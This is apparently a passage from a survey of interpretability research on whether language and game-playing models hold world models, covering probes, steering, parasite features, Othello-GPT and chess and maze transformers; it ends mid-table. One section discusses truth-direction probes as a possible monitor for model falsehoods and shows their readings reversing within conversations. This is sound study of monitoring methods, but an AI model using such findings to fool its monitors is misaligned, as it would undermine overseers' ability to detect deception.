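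The misrepresentation condition requires that an activation can represent the property incorrectly. Suppose a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and we suspect that it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. We can change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then labels the sentence grammatical, we have evidence that the misrepresentation caused the error.

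Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions for information and use similar to Harding's but drops the one for misrepresentation. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly still works for a driver who stays on them, so an inaccurate representation does not always lead to failure. Yetman instead requires that the information support robust behavior, which survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman's conditions cover all behavior to which the feature is relevant, while Harding's apply to one task at a time. This broader scope suits the ontology argument better, because an inventory of a domain should be useful for many tasks.

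It can also be hard to say when a network is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that compares pairs of objects and treats one unequal pair as equal. We could say that it represents equality and gets this pair wrong, or that it correctly represents a slightly different property, "equal, or this particular pair", which fits its behavior perfectly. We can call the network's answer a mistake only if we prefer the simpler description to the more accurate one.

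### Three ways to change an activation

Let v be a vector of length one along which a network seems to record whether a noun is plural. The reading for an activation h is v · h, which is negative for singular nouns and positive for plural ones. Researchers can change this reading in three ways.

- Adding the direction raises the reading by a chosen amount α: h becomes h + αv.
- Erasing the direction sets the reading to zero: h becomes h − (v · h)v.
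- Swapping replaces the reading with one from another run. The network processes a base text, such as one about a key, and a source text, such as one about several keys. The base activation becomes base + (v · source − v · base)v, and the network then finishes the base run.

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), the base activation (1, −2) and the source activation (3, −1).

| Intervention | Resulting activation | Reading along v |
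|---|---|---|
| none | (1, −2) | −1 |
| adding 3v | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 |
| erasing v | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| swapping in the source's reading | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 |

All three interventions change the activation only along v. Adding shows whether the direction can influence the output, although a large α may push the reading beyond any value that real inputs produce. Erasing shows whether the output depends on the direction, although it may have little effect if the network has a second copy of the information. Swapping uses a reading that the network produced, so it comes closest to showing what the network would have done if only this feature had been different.

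Researchers often do not know v in advance, so *distributed alignment search* finds it by training. They first write down an algorithm the network might be following, with an intermediate step such as "is the noun plural?" For any base text and source text, they work out what the algorithm would output if it ran on the base text but this step took its value from the source text. The search then adjusts v by gradient descent so that swaps in the network produce these outputs as often as possible. The score is the proportion of new text pairs for which the swap produces the expected output.

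If the feature may need several dimensions, the search learns a rotation φ of the whole activation space and swaps the first k coordinates:

new activation = φ⁻¹(first k coordinates of φ(source), other coordinates of φ(base)).

The inverse, φ⁻¹, turns the result back into an ordinary activation. With k = 1, this is the same as the swap along v.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One possible algorithm first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find these intermediate answers in sets of individual neurons, but did find them after rotating the network's activations.

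### What adding a direction can show

The best-known demonstration of adding is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. The direction has a strong and specific effect on the output. But the activation was far outside its usual range, so the experiment does not show how the model uses the direction when the bridge comes up in ordinary conversation.

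Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied learned simulators, networks that predict how a video game will continue. In the game Breakout, linear probes on a simulator called IRIS recovered the horizontal positions of the ball (R² of 0.85) and the paddle (R² above 0.999). Non-linear probes raised R² by at most 0.06. The paddle result is little evidence of what the network learned, because a linear probe on the raw pixels did almost equally well. For the ball, probes on the pixels did worse than guessing the average position. But R² for the ball was already 0.83 in the part of IRIS that compresses each frame into tokens, so the transformer that predicts the next tokens added only 0.02.

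Zhang then added the probe directions to activations in IRIS and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Larger additions caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions. However, larger additions of almost any vector will disturb a network more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball's, so the choice of direction matters, but without that comparison we cannot tell whether the paddle's effect was unusually large or the ball's unusually small. Zhang also measured only the size of the change. A stronger test would be to shift the encoded ball to the left and check that the predicted ball moves left. Researchers have done something similar with a network trained on Othello, editing the encoded board and checking which moves the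 network then predicted.

Adding a direction also works inconsistently. According to earlier studies that Braun cites, a steering vector that works on average may do nothing for some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, and strong steering can make the text worse. In Braun's experiments, steering was more reliable when positive and negative examples of a behavior were well separated along the steering direction. Braun suggests that steering fails when a behavior's representation is not linear, so no single vector approximates it well. A direction that steers a behavior on average may therefore fail to represent it for many inputs.

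### Directions for truth

If a language model had a reliable direction for truth, a monitor could detect when the model produced a statement that it represented as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a direction using mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They found that this method identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. They conclude from visualizations, probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of statements linearly.

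*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why predicting text might produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. It quickly memorized individual facts, then much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions.

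A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting something other than truth. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on six datasets of true and false statements. Their probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model had accuracies between 72% and 97%. Accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, for example, would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably detected a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

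Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if indirectly. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina but carry information about objects. However, patterns on the retina are a good guide to objects in most ordinary conditions, so the comparison is less convincing for a correlation that a single "not" can reverse.

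A truth probe's readings can also reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No". They fitted a linear probe to the activation at that answer to predict whether it was correct. The probe worked well on new questions. But when the conversation began with an announcement that it was opposite day and a few examples of wrong answers, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

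The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the correct one. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe that also had to identify the correct answers on opposite day. Even this probe's readings reversed during some longer conversations. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe rated the wrong answers to questions about chakras as more factual than the correct ones, but it still worked for general science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

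Gemma had not written this conversation, so processing a script was enough to cause the reversal. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories that were clearly presented as stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that its knowledge or beliefs have not fundamentally changed. If so, the direction may have a stable meaning after all, something like "what the current speaker would assert", and we were wrong to label it "true". Such a feature would help a model that predicts text, because it has to predict false statements as well as true ones.

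These probes read activations after the model has answered, so they cannot show that it used the direction to choose its answer. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model just before it answered, using a vector that made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same vector made "no" more likely in answer to questions about chakras. It still made "yes" more likely for questions about consciousness after a conversation on that topic. So a vector that steers the model as expected in one long conversation may have a different effect in another.

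### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which assumes that the variables it is looking for lie in linear subspaces. Onion codes show that this can be false. An obvious remedy would be to let φ be any invertible function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes empty, because any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

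- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, which is true of texts.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost always satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

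A single swap shows why the theorem is plausible. Since every input has its own activation, the coordinates φ computes can identify the input. After a swap, some coordinates come from the source and the others from the base, and this mixture need not match the coordinates of any real input. We can therefore design φ⁻¹ to send it to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, φ is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

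To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If we replace its value with one from a text in which the giver was named first, the answer should change to "Kristi". With a non-linear φ, the swaps almost always produced the required answers in untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also worked, though less accurately, in two small trained models that never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

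The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map φ had nearly perfect accuracy before and after this point, but the accuracy of a linear φ rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

Researchers testing whether a network uses a variable must therefore choose between linear and non-linear maps. Allowing only linear maps makes a successful swap informative, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly and will miss the variable otherwise. If researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be before the map itself performs the computation they attribute to the network. Probes raised the same problem, which Hewitt and Liang addressed by testing how well a probe could learn random labels.

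### Whether linearity is only an assumption

One reply is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned φ would generalize. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that had not appeared in training, the swaps had low accuracy, as they would with a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps, and the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

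The transformer's architecture also gives a reason to prefer linear maps in particular. Each block begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so it can immediately use anything that a linear probe can read there. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the network to an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult should be able to as well. But the adult may still succeed if the child fails, just as several layers together may decode what a linear probe cannot. Harding therefore treats linearity as a reasonable constraint on how later layers might read information, though evidence about a particular model could overturn it.

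Linearity is more testable than the dilemma suggests. We assume it when we search only among linear maps, but the search can still fail. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer. When a linear map works in a trained network, fails in the same network with random weights and generalizes to new inputs, we learn that the variable has a linear form in that layer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network might lack the variable or store it non-linearly. Linear swaps can therefore support the claim that some features are linear, but they cannot show that all of them are.

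### False positives from linear maps

Linear maps can also make a network appear to use a feature that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records the gender of a sentence's subject, but no later computation depends on it. The network makes the verb plural if the second coordinate is above zero and singular otherwise. A sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman has (1, −0.5), so both get singular verbs.

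We now swap along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), with the man as base and the woman as source. The source's reading is higher by 1.41, so we add 1.41v to the base. This gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. From the swaps alone, the subject's gender would seem to control whether the verb is plural, but the network never uses gender for this.

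Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature. It combines two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature if both directions exist and the groups of inputs are sufficiently compact and well separated. A similar theorem applies to rotations under stricter conditions.

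They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this method made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced a more believable feature, which seemed to record whether adding the last digits of two numbers requires carrying a one. For example, swapping this feature from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not found a carry feature in this model.

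Further tests suggested that the model does not add numbers this way. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Erasing both directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may add by other means, perhaps with helices like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found. For comparison, the researchers examined subject-verb agreement in Pythia, where the direction that distinguished singular from plural subjects could also be the one that changed the verb.

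Networks can sometimes compensate for an erased component, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the model did not use it. Right angles are not conclusive either. In an earlier exchange, Makelov and others warned that swaps can exploit directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction. *Parasite Features* calls a combination spurious if its two directions are unrelated in the network's normal computation, but defines "unrelated" only informally. We can rely on our knowledge of English grammar for gender and verb number, but for a less familiar feature we may not know which variables a competent network should keep apart. A successful swap is better evidence for premise 3 if erasing the same direction also damages the network's performance in the expected way.

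## When an internal state counts as a world model: the case of Othello

We can judge whether a network uses a feature correctly only if we know what the correct computation is, and for most features of ordinary text nobody knows. In a board game, the state of the world is the position on the board, and the rules determine which moves that position allows. Researchers have therefore studied small networks trained on games and mazes to find out whether a network's internal state can be a model of its domain.

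### Two routes from the world to the model

Li and colleagues, who introduced the robot vacuum cleaner, define a world model in terms of five spaces:

- W contains the possible states of the world.
- X contains the network's inputs, which come from observing the world.
- Z contains the activations at some point inside the network.
- Y contains the outputs.
- M contains the states of a simplified model of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

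There are two routes from W to M. One goes through the network: something observes the world, the earlier layers turn the observation into an activation, and a probe reads the activation. The other bypasses the network and simplifies the world directly, as a person would by marking the robot's position on the plan. M is a world model if both routes give the same result for every state w of the world:

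probe(earlier layers(observation(w))) = simplification(w).

Mathematicians draw the spaces as points and the functions as arrows between them. They say the diagram commutes if all routes from one point to another give the same result.

The probe and the simplification must both be simple. A simple probe might be linear, or just the value of one neuron. A simplification usually counts as simple if a person can describe it. Without this restriction, we could take any function of the activations as the probe, define the simplification as whatever the first route produces, and find a world model in every network. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement, since trained networks rarely compute anything exactly.

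Their worked example is a neuron described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). It belongs to a recurrent network trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next letter, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The neuron's value, one of 4,096 numbers in the network's activation, tracked whether a review was favorable. A threshold on this value alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a linear classifier that used all 4,096.

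Here W contains the reviewers and their opinions, X is the text so far, Y is the next letter, and M is a single number for the writer's sentiment. Suppose a customer's new hammock has just torn. On one route through the diagram, the customer writes a review, the network processes it, and we read the neuron's value. On the other, a person judges what the customer thinks of the hammock. The diagram commutes to the extent that the neuron's value agrees with the person's judgment.

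### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A model can satisfy this definition and still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. One reason for this condition is that word statistics already contain a rough map of the world. Another is a theorem by Takens about systems that evolve by a fixed rule. If the state of such a system consists of n numbers, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct it. The state of a pendulum, for example, consists of its angle and its speed. A network that receives a series of angles might turn out to represent the speed, but the difference between two successive angles already gives a good estimate of it.

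The sentiment neuron passes if we hold the input to the same standard as the activations, because no single letter of a review reveals its sentiment. It does less well compared with functions of whole words. A classifier based on sequences of up to three words scored 91.9% on the same film reviews. On reviews of local businesses, linear classifiers scored 95.6% using the 500,000 most common word sequences and 95.2% using the network's full activation. For long reviews, then, the network's representation of sentiment adds little to a count of word sequences.

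A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function computes M from the network's output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would fail this condition, because its output would already give the sentiment. The sentiment neuron clearly meets it, because its network predicts the next letter, which carries almost no information about the writer's opinion.

A model can meet both conditions and still have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues call a model *causally complete* if M determines the whole output. The sentiment neuron does not meet this condition, because sentiment alone does not determine the next letter. Their weaker condition, *causal*, requires only that M determine some aspect of the output that varies. For the neuron, this could be the sentiment of the text the network generates. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 1, the network generated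 favorable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"). When they fixed it at −1, all the reviews contained complaints, although some also contained praise.

A test of causality has to include activations that no real input produces. Suppose two neurons always match on real reviews, but later layers use only one of them. The other would predict the output's sentiment just as well, and we would have to set the two neurons to different values to discover that it had no effect.

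Finally, a world model is *local* if the diagram commutes only for some states of the world. Unlike the other conditions, which exclude trivial cases, this one relaxes the definition. Because a model may be local, success in one domain doesn't show that it works everywhere. Radford and colleagues suspected such a limit in a network trained only on product reviews, because it seemed insensitive to things like hospitality that matter in restaurant reviews.

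### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, one with black discs and one with white, on a board with 64 squares. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change color. For example, if a row contains a black disc followed by two white ones, black can play on the next square and turn both white discs black. A disc can change color many times in a game, but a list of the squares played does not record these changes.

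Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network received no information about the rules or the board's layout. After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

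They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On the trained network, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Small non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the trained network's best layer, but about 25% of the time on the random network. So the non-linear probes could not have computed the board from the list of moves by themselves.

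To test whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activation during a run until the probe reported a different color for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal with that disc changed. If there were eight legal moves, they took the network's eight highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones that were missing. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activation was left unchanged.

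Half of the test cases were boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and on these the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors compared with a baseline of 2.59. A network that only associated move histories with next moves would have had no history to use for these boards. The edits are also unlikely to depend on a parasite feature, an accidental combination that can make an unused variable seem to control the output, because the researchers fitted the probe only to the board state and did not search for a direction that would change the predictions in the desired way.

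The edits worked best when the researchers repeated them in five successive layers. When they edited only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, because it could still use the unedited activations at earlier moves. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers read and write the same world model. So even if we can read a world model from one layer, we may have to edit several layers to change the output fully.

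The researchers also edited each square in turn to find which ones a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the predicted move legal. In a copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned something about good play.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Othello-GPT at first looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because it used information that linear probes could not read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Linear probes could read the information when they were trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows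 the lowest and highest accuracy of each kind of probe across the layers.

| Probe | Categories | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the disc on a certain square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

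| Situation | First number | Second number | Color of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| black to move, disc is mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| black to move, disc is yours | −1 | 1 | white |
| white to move, disc is mine | 1 | −1 | white |
| white to move, disc is yours | −1 | −1 | black |

The disc is black if the product of the two numbers is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of them separates the black cases from the white ones. A linear probe can at best identify the empty squares and guess the color of the discs on the others. If about half the squares are empty on average, this gives an accuracy of about 75%, which is the highest the linear probes for black and white reached.

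A non-linear probe can multiply the two numbers, and the original probes probably did this. The test on a random network showed that the probes could not compute the board from the moves. It did not rule out the multiplication, because a random network does not contain the two numbers.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board, using a much simpler method. To turn a disc from yours to mine, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. The network's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, versus 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02 errors, versus 2.73. Other evidence does not depend on a probe: some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves.

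The categories "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than black and white because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, whatever their colors. In terms of the definition, the legal moves are a function of M alone if M records ownership, but if M records color, they also depend on whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the network represents different features from the ones the researcher is looking for.

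A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could also abuse this explanation by redefining a feature until some version of it was linear. In Othello-GPT, however, the redefined feature passed tests that were not used to choose it, such as the edits to the board. The result also shows that we cannot assume a network's ontology consists of our categories. Color is a lasting property of a disc, whereas "mine" is a relation between the disc and the player about to move, so a disc that stays black for ten turns alternates between "mine" and "yours."

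The network also represents a kind of event, since a linear probe can identify which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network mostly predicted moves as if that disc had not flipped, averaging 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the subtraction. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

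### Many small rules

If Othello-GPT always derived its moves from the board, the correct board would have to appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer whose activation, passed directly to the unembedding, gave the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

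The network still uses its internal board late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut may be enough. Editing that board at positions after move 30 left 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms working side by side.

Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT has a world model and also relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics". In 2024, researchers traced some of these heuristics to individual neurons. One neuron in the second layer roughly implements the rule that if the latest move was A4, and the neighboring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to hold the opponent's discs. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It also produces errors that later layers have to correct, because it does not take into account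 who owns the discs on B4 and C4.

The step from the board to the legal moves is similarly fragmented. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Some neurons in three of the later layers each respond to the patterns for a single move, and these neurons detect three quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because moves on the edges and in the corners are more likely to be legal late in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network has many independent local rules and no general algorithm, although they could not rule out that it has both.

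Othello-GPT's architecture may leave it little alternative to using many separate checks. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because it would need as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Even an exact algorithm computed this way would look like many separate checks, one for each line on the board. But those checks would all apply the same rule to different lines, whereas the neuron for A4 applies an approximation that is not a rule of Othello.

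### Chess models that make illegal moves

A network that relies on approximate rules should fail in positions where the approximations are wrong. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) deliberately searched for such positions in chess. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be continued, so a single counterexample shows that a model is not sound.

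They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, using different sets of games and different training methods. The models trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. Adversaries then played white against each model, making only legal moves. The strongest adversary chose the move after which the model assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply.

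None of the models was sound. One was trained on ten million random games by ordinary next-token prediction, and the strongest adversary forced it into an illegal move in 97% of games. A model trained the same way on 16 million games people played on the website Lichess seemed more robust. The table below shows roughly how often four adversaries succeeded against it when they started after ten moves from a game in its training data, and when they started after 60 random legal moves.

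| How the adversary chose its moves | Familiar opening | Random opening |
|---|---|---|
| most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 38% | 86% |
| at random | 11% | 50% |
| least likely according to the model | 7% | 37% |
| most likely to mislead a probe for the board | 6% | 25% |

Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this model seemed reliable because it learned to predict good moves, which kept its games close to familiar ones. Several of the other models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess do not change at that point, so those models cannot have been relying on the position alone.

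The last row of the table bears on the third premise of the ontology argument, that the network uses its representations. Confusing the probe was the weakest of the four methods for provoking illegal moves, though it should have been a good one if the model chose its moves using the board that the probe reads. When it succeeded against the models trained on the largest sets of games, at least 80% of the resulting moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read. In those cases, the activation contained enough information to rule out the move, but the model made it anyway. Training the models to predict both the board and the next move did not help noticeably.

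The experiment gives strong evidence that these models apply the rules of chess unreliably, but weaker evidence that they do not use an internal representation of the board. The probes read only the last layer, where a model needs little more than its next move. Earlier layers may already have used the position to choose that move. The Othello experiment edited several layers and directly measured the effect on the model's moves. A similar experiment on the chess models would show whether they use the board differently from Othello-GPT or in the same way but less well.

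### Passages in a maze

Mazes provide a second domain with a known structure. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers a maze as a randomly ordered list of connections between neighboring squares, followed by a start and a goal, and the networks had to continue with the shortest path. Linear probes could reconstruct almost the entire maze from the activation at a single token, just before the path begins. According to *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, an account of the same project, these representations formed at the same time as the networks' performance on new mazes improved sharply.

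The networks sometimes produced paths that passed through walls. On one type of maze, 16% of the larger network's paths did so, although it reached the goal 99% of the time. These experiments also did not show that the networks used the information the probes could decode.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) provided that evidence for two better networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry. In the first layer of both networks, attention heads copy the two squares of each connection to the semicolon that follows it in the list. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and searched for features that indicated a particular connection. Each connection had its own feature in both networks, but in Stan all connections also shared one. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such networks with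 linear probes failed because moving an activation along the probe's direction also disturbed the shared feature.

When Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, the network could plan a path through that connection. Switching off the feature for an existing connection worked less often. They suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible reason is that the input still listed the connection, so later layers could have found it there.

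Stan could not solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, apparently because the lists of connections were too long for the way it encoded token positions. But when the researchers added a connection inside the network without changing the list, Stan used it correctly in 35% of cases. The part of Stan that plans a path can therefore handle some mazes that the network fails to solve from text.

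The maze experiments show that features can also represent a relation, since each one stands for a link between two squares. But they are weaker evidence than Othello that the network built its model. The maze input includes every connection, so the network only has to join two nearby tokens and combine the results, whereas a list of Othello moves doesn't include who owns each disc.

### Which conditions Othello-GPT meets

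Othello-GPT meets the basic definition if M records the owner of each disc. The table below shows how well it meets the further conditions.

| Condition | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
|---|---|
| learned | yes for who owns a disc, no for whether a square is empty |
| emergent | yes, since different boards can allow the same moves |
| causal | yes, even on boards that no game can reach |
| causally complete | no, since other rules also influence the predictions |
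| local | less accurate near the end of the game |

Whether a square is empty fails the first condition because players never remove a disc. Apart from the four center squares, a square is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves, so occupancy is a linear function of the input, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues note. Which player owns an occupied square depends on the order and combination of many moves, so the network had to compute it. This makes Othello-GPT better evidence for the second premise than Llama-2's map of the world, much of which is already present in word statistics.

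This record can count as a world model even though Othello-GPT computes it with local rules, because the definition concerns what the activations contain and what depends on them, not how they are computed. Othello-GPT also differs from the program that plays tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, which has no internal board. Editing one disc in Othello-GPT's record changes which moves the model treats as legal, in agreement with the rules of Othello, so many of the model's local rules must depend on the same record.

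The local rules call into question how general the model is. In Othello, enclosing a line of discs has the same effect everywhere on the board. A network that had learned this as one rule could apply it to a line it had rarely encountered. A network with a separate approximation for each line can be reliable only on lines that came up often enough in its training games. Othello-GPT represents squares, owners and flips, but nobody has found a general concept of an enclosed line in it. The 20 million random training games covered the board so thoroughly that having one rule or many approximations hardly affects the error rate. The difference would matter for the fourth premise, which requires the structure to guide prediction in new situations.

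## Whether models generalize by the laws of the world they predict

The fourth premise of the ontology argument is that a network's structure covers the state of its domain and guides prediction in new situations. Several research groups have tested this premise by studying the network's behavior instead of its activations. They check whether the network treats two histories alike when both lead to the same state, and whether it can use that state for tasks outside its training.

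### Two histories, one state

If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes, the same onward routes are open to both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this fact to build a test for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A network has recovered such a domain if, after every sequence of moves, it accepts exactly the continuations that the current state allows.

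Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can be misleading. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Longer continuations are needed to expose this failure. If a column has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, the first three discs dropped there are legal on both boards, but the fourth is legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some continuation separates any two distinct states, but it may be long.

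Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests. In both, the network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

- Compression: two histories lead to the same state. The researchers generate 30 continuations after the first history, and the network passes only if it also accepts all of them after the second.
- Distinction: two histories lead to different states. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes between them that are correct, and recall is the share of the real differences that it makes.

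### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The researchers trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. All the models produced valid routes for new pairs of start and destination at least 96% of the time.

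| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

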